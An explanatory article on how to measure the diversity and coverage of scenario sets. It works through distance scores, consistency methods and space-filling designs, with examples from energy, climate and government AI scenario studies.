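# Measuring the diversity and coverage of scenario sets, from energy and climate research to AI futures

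## What it means for a few scenarios to cover many futures

A scenario is a description of one possible future, in words, numbers or both, usually without a stated probability. Governments, companies and research groups usually publish scenarios in sets, commonly of three to ten, and readers treat a scenario set as representing a much larger range of possible futures. Measuring the diversity and coverage of a set means quantifying how much its scenarios differ from one another and how much of the larger range they leave out. Most of the measures come from energy and climate research, where computer models can produce thousands of scenarios. The same questions apply to the scenarios that governments and think tanks now write about artificial intelligence.

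*Scenario techniques for energy and environmental research* (Guivarch, Lempert and Trutnevyte, 2017) traces the use of scenarios to the years after the Second World War, when Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, wrote stories about the future as if told by people living in it, and Gaston Berger developed similar methods in France. In the 1960s the oil company Shell took up the technique to test its strategy against discontinuities and surprises. There is no universal definition of a scenario, but most definitions require a plausible account based on coherent and internally consistent assumptions. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (Seeve and Vilkkumaa, 2022) distinguishes forecasts of what is most likely to happen, normative scenarios of how to reach a given target, and explorative scenarios of what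 can happen. Coverage matters most for explorative scenarios, because a set of them is supposed to prepare its users for a range of possible futures.

### Why analysts stop at a handful

Suppose an analyst describes the future with ten variables, each of which can be low, middle or high. That gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, distinct futures. An eleventh variable raises the number to 177,147. If each variable had four levels instead of three, ten variables would give about a million combinations, as Seeve and Vilkkumaa point out. A person who spent five minutes on each of the 59,049 futures would need more than 600 eight-hour days.

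Analysts can rule out the many combinations that make no sense. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how the office did this for an earlier set of scenarios from 2023. It chose five uncertainties about AI and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Checking each pair of outcomes for incoherence left 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. Even a shortlist of 13 allows 1,287 sets of five, which is a lot to compare by eye.

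Readers' attention is one limit on how many scenarios a set can include. Seeve and Vilkkumaa note that people usually find it hard to compare many qualitatively different scenarios, and authors typically write full narratives for three to five. Simulation models add to the difficulty because they can generate far more scenarios than most decision processes can use, as Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) observe in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*.

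Computing time also limits how many scenarios a set can contain. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven common scenarios that climate modelling centres around the world will run for the next round of projections. The centres must simulate each scenario to the year 2150, and the paper encourages at least five runs of each so that natural variability is not mistaken for an effect of emissions. Following that recommendation takes at least 35 long simulations per climate model.

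To limit the number of combinations, analysts often keep only two variables, use them as axes and write one scenario for each of the four quadrants. The think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) compares its five AI scenarios on a similar chart, with the speed of AI progress on one axis and the concentration of development on the other. It notes that the axes are not precisely defined and that the placements are approximate. Two axes are easy to understand, but they leave the analyst to decide every other variable by intuition. Seeve and Vilkkumaa report that critics of the method also say starting from the extremes of two axes can polarise thinking.

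### Variable spaces, inputs and outcomes

An analyst compares scenarios on a set of variables, and the possible combinations of their values form a variable space. Each scenario is one point in that space. Seeve and Vilkkumaa use the example of a hypothetical Finnish electricity sales company facing six uncertain factors: the focus of energy regulation, the electricity price, the competitive field, the rate at which customers leave, technology and digitalisation, and the Finnish economy. Three factors have four levels each and the other three have three, so the space holds 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 points. Each scenario can be written as six level numbers, such as (4, 3, 4, 3, 2, 3).

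If the company fed all 1,728 combinations into a model of its finances, the results would make up an ensemble, a large collection of scenarios or model runs from which an analyst may choose a set. The six factors would form the input space, the variable space of the model's assumptions. Profits and customer numbers would form the outcome space, the variable space of its results. Two scenarios can be far apart in the input space but close together in the outcome space, or the reverse. Van Vuuren and colleagues stress that many different social and economic developments could produce similar emissions. The same quantity can also be an outcome of one model and an input to another. Integrated assessment models, which link the economy, energy, land use and emissions, produce emissions as an outcome, and climate models use emissions as an input to calculate temperature. A claim that a set is diverse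 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the space in which diversity is measured.

Some researchers use the word "scenario" for something larger than a single point. In *Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering*, Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser (2024) use it for a region of model inputs together with the similar results those inputs produce.

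The Government Office for Science developed its 2026 AI scenarios without a simulation model. They use six uncertainties: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Each is scored from 1 to 5, so whole-number scores give 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations, of which the office describes five. Its scenario "Slow Burn", in which AI progress slows and disruption stays limited, is at (1, 3, 4, 1, 1, 3). The six uncertainties mix the input space with the outcome space. Labour displacement is partly a consequence of capability and adoption, as the office acknowledges, so two scenarios that differ in capability will tend to differ in displacement too, and simply counting differences would record much the same contrast twice.

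A gap is a region of this space that no scenario in the collection occupies. For example, none of the office's five scenarios combines high capability with low adoption. The office states that its scenarios generally assume higher capability drives higher adoption, but that this combination is possible.

### Four properties that come apart

Diversity is how different the members of a set are from one another. It is a property of the set, not of any single scenario. *Polyscene* (2026) makes this point about the requirement that scenarios differ in structure rather than being variations on one base case. Coverage is how much of the variable space lies near at least one member. It can also mean the share of the space that falls within the range the members span, and the two measures can give different results. Representativeness is how well the members match the distribution of an ensemble,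 so that crowded regions get more members than empty ones. Probability is how likely the set's range is to contain what actually happens.

A single variable is enough to distinguish these. Suppose a grid planner considers growth in electricity demand by 2040 of anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, and 90 of 100 model runs fall between 40 and 60 percent. The table compares three possible sets of three scenarios.

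| Growth in the three scenarios (percent) | Average distance between members | Farthest that any value from 0 to 100 lies from a member | Members between 40 and 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 100 | 66.7 | 45 | 0 of 3 |
| 20, 50, 80 | 40 | 20 | 1 of 3 |
| 40, 50, 60 | 13.3 | 40 | 3 of 3 |

The set of 0, 10 and 100 is the most diverse of the three by average distance, and it spans the entire range. But growth of 55 percent is 45 points from the nearest member of that set, a larger gap than any left by the tightly bunched set of 40, 50 and 60. The evenly spread set of 20, 50 and 80 covers the range best because no value is more than 20 points from a member, though it is less diverse than the first set. The bunched set represents the ensemble best but does poorly on diversity.

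None of these figures gives a probability. Demand growth of 70 percent would fall inside two of the ranges but outside the 40 to 60 percent range, and a drop in demand would fall outside all three. To estimate the probability of either outcome, the planner needs a probability distribution for demand, and having 100 runs is not enough to provide one. The runs may share a wrong assumption, or may be in the ensemble only because certain modelling teams happened to submit them.

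Range is an even weaker guide to coverage when there are more variables. For example, if electricity prices also vary from 0 to 100, a set could have one scenario with demand and prices both at 0 and another with both at 100. The set would span the full range of each variable but include no scenario with high demand and low prices.

The literature does not consistently distinguish diversity from coverage. Le Blansch, in a thesis on power system models, calls a set of alternatives diverse when it covers the space of possibilities as evenly as possible, which is coverage in the sense used here. Seeve and Vilkkumaa show why treating the two as the same can mislead. Methods that choose scenarios by maximising the distances between them may leave out some levels of a factor, including developments that workshop participants thought relevant and plausible. Their own method requires every level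 to appear at least once, so the electricity company needs at least four scenarios, since each scenario can use only one level of a four-level factor. A set that meets this requirement may still include only a few of the 1,728 possible combinations of levels.

*Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) presents an optimisation method for finding sets of scenarios that are diverse, plausible and comprehensive. Comprehensiveness is treated separately from diversity, and means that the set gives as complete an account of possible developments as it can. In a test on Schelling's segregation model, a simple simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, the method produced more diverse, plausible and comprehensive sets than three earlier methods. The result shows that a search can pursue all three aims together, but it is weaker evidence that the sets improve decisions,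 since a method should do well on the criteria it optimises for.

### Deep uncertainty and the case for spanning a range

An analyst who trusted a probability distribution could draw scenarios from it, or take its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Under deep uncertainty, there is no agreed distribution to use. Guivarch and colleagues define deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or decision makers cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the models that relate the forces shaping the future, the probability distributions of the key variables in those models, and the value of alternative outcomes.

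Two groups of experts with different probability distributions would sample different sets of scenarios, and choosing between the sets would mean choosing between the groups. Even when the distribution is sound, a small sample can miss important futures. If a dangerous region of the space holds a tenth of the probability, three independent draws will miss it 73 percent of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). A planner who wants to know whether a policy survives in that region therefore needs to include it deliberately. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) describes the aim of robust decision making as finding policies that perform well across a wide range of futures, whereas traditional optimisation seeks the best policy for one. For robust decision making, an unlikely scenario can be worth including because it tests something the others do not.

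Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to attach probabilities to their seven climate scenarios on similar grounds. They write that probabilistic emissions projections exist but depend on choices of method and subjective judgments that the research community does not widely share. They still have to judge likelihood to set the range of emissions, because they want one scenario with emissions "as high as plausible" and another as low as plausible, and they define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood of occurring. They also expect the scenarios at the edges of the range to be less likely than those in the interior, and they accept that the real future may fall outside it.

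Evidence can also reduce deep uncertainty. The Government Office for Science writes that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by collecting more data, which seems too strong. Van Vuuren and colleagues dropped the previous round's highest emissions pathway as no longer plausible, citing trends in the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. This evidence narrowed the range of plausible emissions but did not produce an agreed probability distribution within that range.

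*Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions* still uses a probability distribution. It proposes treating all the uncertainties as jointly normal, the many-variable version of the bell curve, even where they are not naturally numerical. It then places scenarios along the distribution's principal components, the directions in which the uncertainties vary most. The method needs relatively few numerical judgments, but it assumes the shape of the distribution, which is one of the things experts dispute under deep uncertainty.

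### Two ways a set goes wrong

*Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues, 2016) identifies two main ways a scenario set can fail to span a range. In the first, which it calls conservatism, all the scenarios stay close to a perceived business-as-usual path. The second is a lack of balance, in which a set arbitrarily mixes some conservative scenarios with some extreme ones. Guivarch and colleagues describe this second failure as going to extremes in one direction while staying conservative in others.

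Both cause problems when people use the set to test a plan. If the grid planner works only with demand growth of 40, 50 and 60 percent, almost any sensible investment plan will pass, and the planner may wrongly conclude that the plan is robust. If the scenarios are 40, 50 and 100 percent, the planner will examine a boom closely and never consider stagnation, even though nobody argued that stagnation mattered less.

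Conservatism is easy to detect because the distances between members are small. Imbalance can be harder to detect because a lopsided set can have the same average distance as an even one. The average is 40 points in both the lopsided set of 40, 50 and 100 and the even set of 20, 50 and 80. Only a check on coverage shows the difference. Zero growth is 40 points from the nearest member of the lopsided set and 20 from the nearest member of the even one.

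Carlsen, Eriksson and their co-authors responded with a procedure called Scenario Diversity Analysis, which takes a list of variables with their possible states and generates sets of scenarios that are maximally different by a quantitative measure. They reason that such sets best span the feasible scenarios. Whether this follows depends on the measure, since among the demand sets, the one with the greatest average distance had the worst coverage. They also applied the analysis after the fact to the storylines behind the emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, and found that the storylines were not maximally diverse. Alone, this is a mild criticism, because a set assembled for other reasons would reach a mathematical maximum only by accident. It would carry more weight alongside a measure of how far short the storylines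 fell and a list of the feasible combinations that a more diverse set would have included.

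## Scoring a set by the distances between its scenarios

Scenario Diversity Analysis and most similar methods use the same basic calculation. The analyst chooses variables, puts them on a common scale, weights them, and computes the distance between every pair of scenarios. A formula then turns the distances within a set into a single score, and a search finds the set with the highest score. Each step involves a choice, and several of these choices can change which set scores highest.

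### Turning scenarios into coordinates

Model runs come as numbers, but a price in euros and a market share in percent have no common unit. The usual remedy is to rescale each variable so that its lowest value in the ensemble becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

normalised value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Eker and Kwakkel (2017), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, rescale their variables this way before measuring distances. The rescaled distances depend heavily on the most extreme runs. Suppose electricity prices in an ensemble range from 40 to 120 euros per megawatt-hour, so the lowest and highest prices differ by 1 after rescaling. Adding a run with a price of 840 euros shrinks that difference to 0.1, and price then contributes much less to the distances between the other runs.

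Scenarios written in words must be coded as numbers before the distances between them can be calculated. For the Finnish electricity company described earlier, Seeve and Vilkkumaa describe each level of each factor in words. The competitive field can stay traditional, or new players can enter from different industries. Customer churn, the rate at which customers leave, ranges from under 8 percent a year to over 15 percent. Churn levels have an order, so low churn is farther from high churn than from the middle level. The levels of the competitive field have no such order, so if they were numbered 1 to 4, the difference between two numbers would not measure how far apart the levels are. For a factor like this, the analyst can set the distance to 0 when two scenarios share a level and 1 when they do not.

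This choice of coding affects which levels the set includes. Suppose four scenarios share a factor with levels 1, 2 and 3. If two scenarios have level 1 and two have level 3, the average difference between pairs is 1.33. Changing one of the level 1 scenarios to level 2 lowers the average to 1.17, so a search that maximises distance and treats levels as quantities will tend to drop the middle level. Counting mismatches instead favours including the middle level, because the average is 0.83 with it and 0.67 without it. Seeve and Vilkkumaa's objection that maximising distance can leave out whole levels is therefore strongest where levels are coded as ordered numbers.

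### Manhattan and Euclidean distance

Once every scenario has coordinates, the analyst needs a rule for the distance between two of them. Manhattan distance adds up the differences on each variable, like a walk along a street grid:

d(j, k) = Σᵢ vᵢ × |fᵢⱼ − fᵢₖ|

Here fᵢⱼ is the normalised value of variable i in scenario j, and vᵢ is the weight the analyst gives that variable. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the two points:

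d(j, k) = √( Σᵢ (fᵢⱼ − fᵢₖ)² )

Eker and Kwakkel use unweighted Euclidean distance, and they report that Carlsen's group used weighted Manhattan distance. If two scenarios are at opposite ends of one variable scaled from 0 to 1 and identical on nine others, both distances are 1 without weights. If they instead differ by 0.1 on all ten variables, the Manhattan distance is still 1, but the Euclidean distance is only 0.32. Euclidean distance therefore favours sets whose scenarios differ greatly on a few variables over sets whose scenarios differ slightly on many.

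Correlated variables distort the distances under either rule. Suppose an analyst includes both the gas price and the electricity price, and the two always move together. Under Manhattan distance, a scenario with high prices is 2 away from one with low prices, while scenarios that differ only in energy regulation are 1 apart. Energy prices therefore count twice as much as regulation, even if the analyst did not intend this. Giving each price a weight of one half corrects this when the correlation is perfect. When the correlation is only partial, no weight is obviously right, because the electricity price then adds some information. Equal weights do not avoid the problem, because a theme counts for more when the analyst lists more variables under it.

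### From pairs to a single score

Four scenarios make six pairs, so the analyst has six distances to combine. Eker and Kwakkel take their formula from Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues:

D = (1 − w) × smallest distance + w × mean distance

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. The mean distance raises the score of a set that is spread out, and the smallest distance lowers the score of a set containing two nearly identical scenarios. An example with two variables, each running from 0 to 1, shows why the formula needs both terms. One set has a scenario at each corner of the square formed by the variables. The other has two identical scenarios at one corner and two more at the opposite corner.

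| Set of four scenarios | Manhattan distances of the six pairs | Smallest | Mean | D with w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at each corner | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| Two at (0, 0), two at (1, 1) | 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The set of four different futures has the same mean Manhattan distance as the set of two futures that each appear twice. This mean is the average difference on the first variable plus the average difference on the second, so it depends on how many scenarios are high or low on each variable and ignores which values occur together. In both sets, each variable has two low values and two high ones, so the means are equal. The smallest distance does distinguish the sets, as would mean Euclidean distance, which is 1.14 for the four corners and 0.94 for the duplicated pairs.

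The choice of w, the weight on the mean distance, can decide which set scores higher. Among the grid planner's demand scenarios, the lopsided set of 0, 10 and 100 percent has a smallest distance of 10 and a mean of 66.7, while the even set of 20, 50 and 80 has a smallest distance of 30 and a mean of 40. With w = 0.5, the lopsided set scores 38.3 and the even set 35. The even set scores higher only when w is below about 0.43, and the planner can't work out from electricity demand which side of 0.43 to choose. Of all possible sets of three, 0, 50 and 100 scores highest at w = 0.5, with 58.3. That set is sensible, but it leaves some values 25 points from the nearest scenario, compared with at most 20 for the even set. A score based on the distances between members favours members near the edges, and measures of empty space correct for this by starting from the points that no member is near.

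Eker and Kwakkel report that Trutnevyte, in 2013 work on energy mixes, scored each scenario by its Euclidean distance from a reference scenario and chose those with the highest scores. This directly counters conservatism, because it favours the scenarios that depart most from the expected path. However, it can select near-duplicates. If the reference is at (0, 0), scenarios at (1, 1) and (1, 0.95) both score near the maximum, and a planner who picked both would have little more than one alternative future.

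Eker and Kwakkel also describe a 2015 method by Comes and colleagues that uses distance to remove duplicates. It treats two scenarios as equivalent when the weighted average of the differences between their outcomes falls below a threshold, then selects one scenario from each class of equivalents according to its reliability. The threshold determines how many scenarios remain, so the analyst does not have to choose the number in advance. But the threshold alone does not always define the classes. If it is 0.1, a scenario at 0.08 is equivalent to scenarios at 0 and 0.16, which are not equivalent to each other, so the analyst needs another rule to assign the middle scenario to a class.

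### Searching for the highest score

Finding the best set with certainty requires scoring every possible set, and the number of sets grows quickly. Eker and Kwakkel tested the approach on the lake problem, a standard exercise in which a town decides how much phosphorus to release each year. Pollution brings economic benefits, but past a threshold it can damage the lake irreversibly. They ran five randomly formed policies under each of 500 sampled sets of conditions, for a total of 2,500 runs. They kept the 206 runs in which all four outcomes (peak pollution, economic utility, the stability of pollution policy and the share of years below the threshold) fell in the worse half of the ensemble.

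The 206 runs form about 72 million sets of four, and their program scored every one with w = 0.5. There would have been about 2.9 billion sets of five, or about 1.6 trillion sets of four from the original 2,500 runs. Some filtering before the search is therefore hard to avoid, but any run the filter removes cannot appear in the final set.

The winning four scenarios lay in distant corners of the filtered outcome space. In one, pollution stayed low but the town gained little economically. Another had high pollution, poor reliability and low utility. Eker and Kwakkel then searched for good pollution policies under each of the four scenarios and tested them across 1,000 new sets of conditions. The policies found under the four scenarios were more varied, and mostly more robust, than those found under a single reference scenario.

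They also repeated the exercise with four scenarios picked at random from the 2,500, a comparison that studies of scenario selection often omit. After they dropped unreliable policies, 37 candidates remained from the selected scenarios and 53 from the random ones. Each group contained one policy that did better than the median on all four objectives under one measure of robustness, and two under a second measure. Eker and Kwakkel concluded that systematic selection gave no significant advantage in this case. This may be partly because the best and worst of the four selected scenarios led to highly similar policies, even though the search had chosen them for being far apart.

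One random draw on one stylised model is too little evidence to show whether diversity helps in general. The random scenarios also came from the whole ensemble and the selected ones from its worse part, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distance. Still, the result weakens the assumption that a high score makes a set more useful, and suggests that anyone proposing a diversity score should compare sets chosen with it to random sets, preferably many.

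### Consistency and the coverage of levels

When scenarios are combinations of levels and not model runs, the search can return futures that make no sense. Tietje's method from 2005 deals with this by maximising internal consistency and difference together. The two aims pull against each other, as Seeve and Vilkkumaa's example shows. They ask experts to rate every pair of levels from −3, for levels that can hardly coexist, to 3, for levels that fit together well. With J factors, the consistency of a combination s is the average of its ratings:

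c(s) = 2 / (J(J − 1)) × (sum of the ratings of all pairs of levels in s)

Three of the company's factors are competitive field, churn and technology. In the combination (1, 1, 1), competition stays traditional, churn is low and technology evolves gradually. Its ratings are 3, 3 and 3, so the average is 3. If new players enter from other industries and the other two factors stay the same, the ratings are −3, −3 and 3, and the average falls to −1.

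An average lets good pairs compensate for a bad one. Analysts who think one contradiction should rule out a future can rate the contradictory pair at minus infinity. Tietje prefers to multiply the ratings. Seeve and Vilkkumaa note that this is equivalent to adding their logarithms, and warn that excluding combinations over one perceived inconsistency can discard interesting futures.

The three factors have 36 combinations, and the six most consistent fall into two families. Three of them, (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1), describe fairly calm markets. The other three, (4, 3, 3), (3, 3, 3) and (4, 3, 2), have high churn. Picking scenarios by consistency alone would therefore produce similar versions of two kinds of scenario.

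Seeve and Vilkkumaa's rule that every level must appear prevents this, and here it again requires at least four scenarios. Each combination receives a weight of K + K^(1−q), where K is the minimum number of scenarios and q is the rank of the combination's consistency value, with the lowest value ranked 1. The program then finds the set with the smallest total weight that includes every level. In the example, the weights are 5 for the four combinations with a consistency of 2.33, 4.25 for the one at 2.67 and 4.0625 for (1, 1, 1). Every weight is above 4 and at most 5, so any set of four scenarios weighs less than any larger set. Among sets of four, the formula favours the one whose least consistent member is most consistent.

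The solution is (4, 3, 2), (3, 3, 3), (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1), each with a consistency of 2.33. It leaves out the two most consistent combinations. When Seeve and Vilkkumaa extend the list to the 13 most consistent combinations, another set becomes possible, made up of those two plus (3, 3, 2) and (2, 2, 1). Its average consistency is higher, at 2.42, but it ranks lower because two of its members have a consistency of only 2.

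These two sets score the same on distance. In both, the closest scenarios differ on two of the three factors, and the average pair differs on 2.67. The choice therefore depends on consistency, where the gap is small, since a fall from 2.33 to 2 is one point on one of three ratings. If the experts had rated a few pairs slightly differently, the company could have ended up with different scenarios.

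Unlike an exhaustive search by distance, the method does not have to search for sets among all the combinations. Once it has found a solution with the minimum number of scenarios, extending the list to less consistent combinations will not improve that solution, except in a rare case of ties. This saves time, which matters because Seeve and Vilkkumaa intend the method for workshops, where participants want results immediately. They used it with the Finnish National Emergency Supply Organization to identify scenarios for its strategy.

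### Replacing levels with a continuous distribution

In *Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions*, Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki object to using levels at all. They argue that dividing a factor into levels is fairly arbitrary, and that the probability of any one scenario then depends on how finely the analyst divided the factors. The approach also requires many judgments, with experts having to rate 183 pairs of levels for the electricity company's six factors.

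Their normal-distribution method replaces the levels with a continuous scale for each uncertainty and places scenarios along the distribution's principal components. Zero is the expected outcome, and the outcome should fall below −2 or above 2 only about 5 percent of the time. For births per woman in the developed world, they suggest that zero might mean about 1.5. Outcomes with no natural order have to be reworded, so who wins an election becomes the level of support for a given party. Experts or data then supply a correlation for each pair of uncertainties, which means only 15 numbers for six uncertainties.

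Suppose two uncertainties have a correlation of 0.6. The first principal component runs through the cases where both are high or both are low, and accounts for 80 percent of the variance. The second runs through the cases where one is high and the other low. Going two standard deviations in both directions along each component gives four scenarios, at (1.79, 1.79), (−1.79, −1.79), (0.89, −0.89) and (−0.89, 0.89). All four are equally plausible under the assumed distribution. The set still includes combinations of high and low values, but they are closer to the centre. This method accounts for correlation directly, whereas using a plain distance score could just as easily lead to a scenario at (2, −2) as at (2, 2).

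The method's weakness is that its results depend heavily on correlations that experts may only be guessing. With a correlation of 0.6, the probability density at (2, 2) is about 1,800 times the density at (2, −2). With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 14 times. A panel discussing regulation and digitalisation seems unlikely to be able to tell 0.3 from 0.6 reliably. Aalto and colleagues also assume that relationships are linear, so the method cannot represent two factors that are independent in ordinary conditions but tightly linked in a crisis.

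Seeve and Vilkkumaa avoid probabilities at this stage for a different reason: estimating them may pull the scenarios back towards business as usual. Aalto and colleagues reply in effect that people make judgments about the future anyway, and that writing them down as a distribution lets someone test them later against forecasts and observations. Both points seem right. An explicit distribution is easier to correct, but correction can take years, and the people using the scenarios have to plan in the meantime.

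### What published sets score

A set's score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other possible sets. Three variables with two levels each give eight possible scenarios, which correspond to the corners of a cube. There are 70 ways to choose four of them. With Manhattan distance and w = 0.5, these sets of four score 1.37 on average. Only two sets reach the highest possible score of 2.00, and in both, every pair of scenarios differs on exactly two variables.

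An analyst who builds scenarios from two axes will usually miss both. Suppose the first two variables are the axes and the third follows the first, as when an author assumes that fast technical progress always brings fast adoption. The scenarios are then (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Their mean distance is 2, the highest possible for a set of four, but the smallest distance is only 1, and the score is 1.50. This is a little better than average and well short of the best. The set also contains no future in which the first and third variables differ. In Steinmann and colleagues' test on the segregation model, their optimised search outperformed scenario matrices, the family that includes two-axis charts, among other methods.

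Even in this small cube, 68 of the 70 sets are not maximally diverse, the same verdict that Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues gave on the storylines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* assessed the panel's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* more specifically. It used cross-impact balance, which scores storylines for internal consistency and can also construct a very large number of new ones. It found that the four main storylines varied widely in consistency and that one type of future, with highly carbon-intensive development, was underrepresented. A reader can act on that finding by writing a scenario of that type.

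A later study, *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets* (Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues, 2024), reached a more favourable conclusion. It applied scenario diversity analysis to six major global sets used in climate and environmental research and found that they performed relatively well. It also noted that the classic ways of structuring scenarios, and the number of scenarios in a set, raise questions about a trade-off between covering more possible futures and adding redundancy.

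The cube shows how this trade-off arises. Two scenarios at opposite corners score 3.00. The best set of four scores 2.00 and the best set of five 1.40, because any corner added to the best four is only one step from three of them. All eight corners together score 1.36, although they cover every combination. Adding a scenario can never increase the smallest distance, and the highest possible mean distance tends to fall as the set grows. Raw scores therefore favour small sets and are not a fair way to compare a set of three with a set of six.

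Dividing each score by the highest possible score for a set of the same size removes most of this bias. The two-axis set then reaches 75 percent of its maximum. But the opposite pair and the full set of eight both reach 100 percent, so the adjusted score doesn't help an analyst decide how many scenarios to write.

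## Filling the input space and searching the outcome space

Analysts can use a diversity score only to rank scenarios that already exist. When the scenarios come from a model, analysts must first decide which combinations of assumptions to run, and the final set cannot include a future that none of those runs produces. Statisticians call the list of input combinations a design. Most designs spread the runs evenly over the input space. Other methods use the results of earlier runs to direct later ones towards outcomes that no run has reached.

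### From full grids to Latin hypercubes

The simplest design is a full grid, in which the analyst picks a few levels for each variable and runs every combination. Five levels of two variables take 25 runs. If only one variable affects the outcome, those runs give five different results, each repeated five times.

Latin hypercube sampling avoids this repetition. *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs* (Lin and Tang, 2022) gives an example with five runs and three variables, each from 0 to 1. The analyst cuts the range of each variable into five equal slices, then shuffles the slice numbers separately for each variable. The shuffled orders are 5, 4, 1, 3, 2 for the first variable; 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 for the second; and 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 for the third. The first run takes the first number in each list, so it falls in slice 5 of the first variable, slice 3 of the second and slice 1 of the third.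 A random draw within each slice then sets the exact values, here 0.93, 0.51 and 0.16. The analyst builds the other four runs the same way, so every slice of every variable contains exactly one run.

Shuffling can still leave large holes. In this example the slice numbers of the first two variables have a correlation of −0.7, and none of the five runs has both variables in the lower half of their ranges. Lin and Tang warn that a random Latin hypercube can fall roughly along a diagonal like this. One remedy is to build it from an orthogonal array, a table in which every pair of levels appears equally often. Their example has nine runs and four variables. For any two of the variables, cutting both ranges into thirds gives nine boxes, and each box contains exactly one run. A full grid with three levels would need 81 runs, but it would also cover every combination of three variables. Any three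 variables have 27 boxes, so nine runs leave at least 18 of them empty.

### Sobol sequences and discrepancy

A Sobol sequence places runs by a fixed rule instead of shuffling them. With two variables, a common version begins at (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). These four runs put one point in each quadrant of the square and one in each quarter of each variable's range. After eight runs, every eighth of each range has one point. The analyst can therefore stop, look at the results and continue the same sequence, whereas a Latin hypercube of five runs has no free slice for a sixth. The balance of a Sobol sequence is best when the number of runs is a power of two.

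Sobol sequences belong to a family that mathematicians call low-discrepancy sequences. Discrepancy measures how far the runs depart from an even spread:

discrepancy = largest value, over all boxes, of | share of runs in the box − share of the space in the box |

The usual version counts only boxes that start at the lowest value of every variable. For the grid planner's demand scenarios of 40, 50 and 60 percent, the worst box goes from 0 to just under 40. It covers 40 percent of the range but contains no scenarios, so the discrepancy is 0.40. The even set of 20, 50 and 80 has a discrepancy of 0.20. In the lopsided set of 0, 10 and 100, two thirds of the scenarios lie in the lowest tenth of the range, so the discrepancy is 0.57.

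Low discrepancy is useful when each part of the space should count in proportion to its size, but it is less useful for finding gaps. Adding a second scenario at 50 to the even set raises the discrepancy from 0.20 to 0.25, though no value is farther from a scenario than before. *Numerical studies of space filling designs* (Damblin, Couplet and Iooss, 2013) compares optimised Latin hypercubes on discrepancy, on the distances between points and on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects all the points. It also examines the designs two variables at a time.

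### Why the most diverse points can cover worst

Two distance criteria correspond to diversity and coverage. A maximin design makes the smallest distance between any two runs as large as possible. A minimax design makes the fill distance as small as possible. The fill distance is the farthest that any point of the space lies from its nearest run:

h = max over all points x of ( min over all runs i of d(x, xᵢ) )

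For a single variable, this is the farthest distance from a member in the table of demand scenarios. The most diverse set in that table had the worst coverage. The same conflict between diversity and coverage appears with four runs in a unit square, using Manhattan distance.

| Position of the four runs | Smallest distance between runs | Fill distance |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter positions: (0.25, 0.25), (0.25, 0.75), (0.75, 0.25), (0.75, 0.75) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
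| Corners: (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The corners are twice as far apart as the quarter positions, but the centre of the square is then 1 away from every run. With the quarter positions, no point is more than 0.5 from the nearest run. The corners would do better on the Carlsen score, and Lin and Tang observe that maximin designs tend to place points towards or on the boundary.

The conflict in the square shrinks as the number of runs grows. A ten-by-ten grid has a fill distance of 0.11 if it includes the edges and 0.10 if its points are at the centres of the cells. *Rotated sphere packing designs* (2016) notes that maximin designs are usually good by the minimax criterion too, and that they are more popular because they are easier to construct. This is reassuring for 100 runs and two variables, but much less so for a set of four scenarios.

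The runs in a maximin design can also bunch up when viewed one variable at a time. Four runs at the corners of a square, for example, use only two values of each variable. A maximin Latin hypercube avoids this by dividing each variable's range into as many equal slices as there are runs and placing one run in each slice. Among the designs that meet this condition, it has the largest minimum distance between runs. Finding the best one is hard, and *Design of Experiments for Emulations* (2025) reports that most studies use heuristic searches, which do not guarantee the largest possible separation.

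### How thin an affordable design becomes

Halving the fill distance in a square takes about four times as many runs, because each grid cell has to be split along both variables. With ten variables, it takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many. *Large ensemble exploration of global energy transitions under national emissions pledges* (2025) analyses 5,760 runs of a global model, which would be enough for a full grid of at most 12 variables with two levels each.

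In *The benefits of exploring a large scenario space for future energy systems*, Frey, Cao and colleagues computed more than 11,000 scenarios of Germany's power supply in 2030, sampling 80 input parameters. Splitting each parameter's range into a low and a high half gives about 1.2 × 10²⁴ combinations. Their runs could cover at most about one in 10²⁰ of them.

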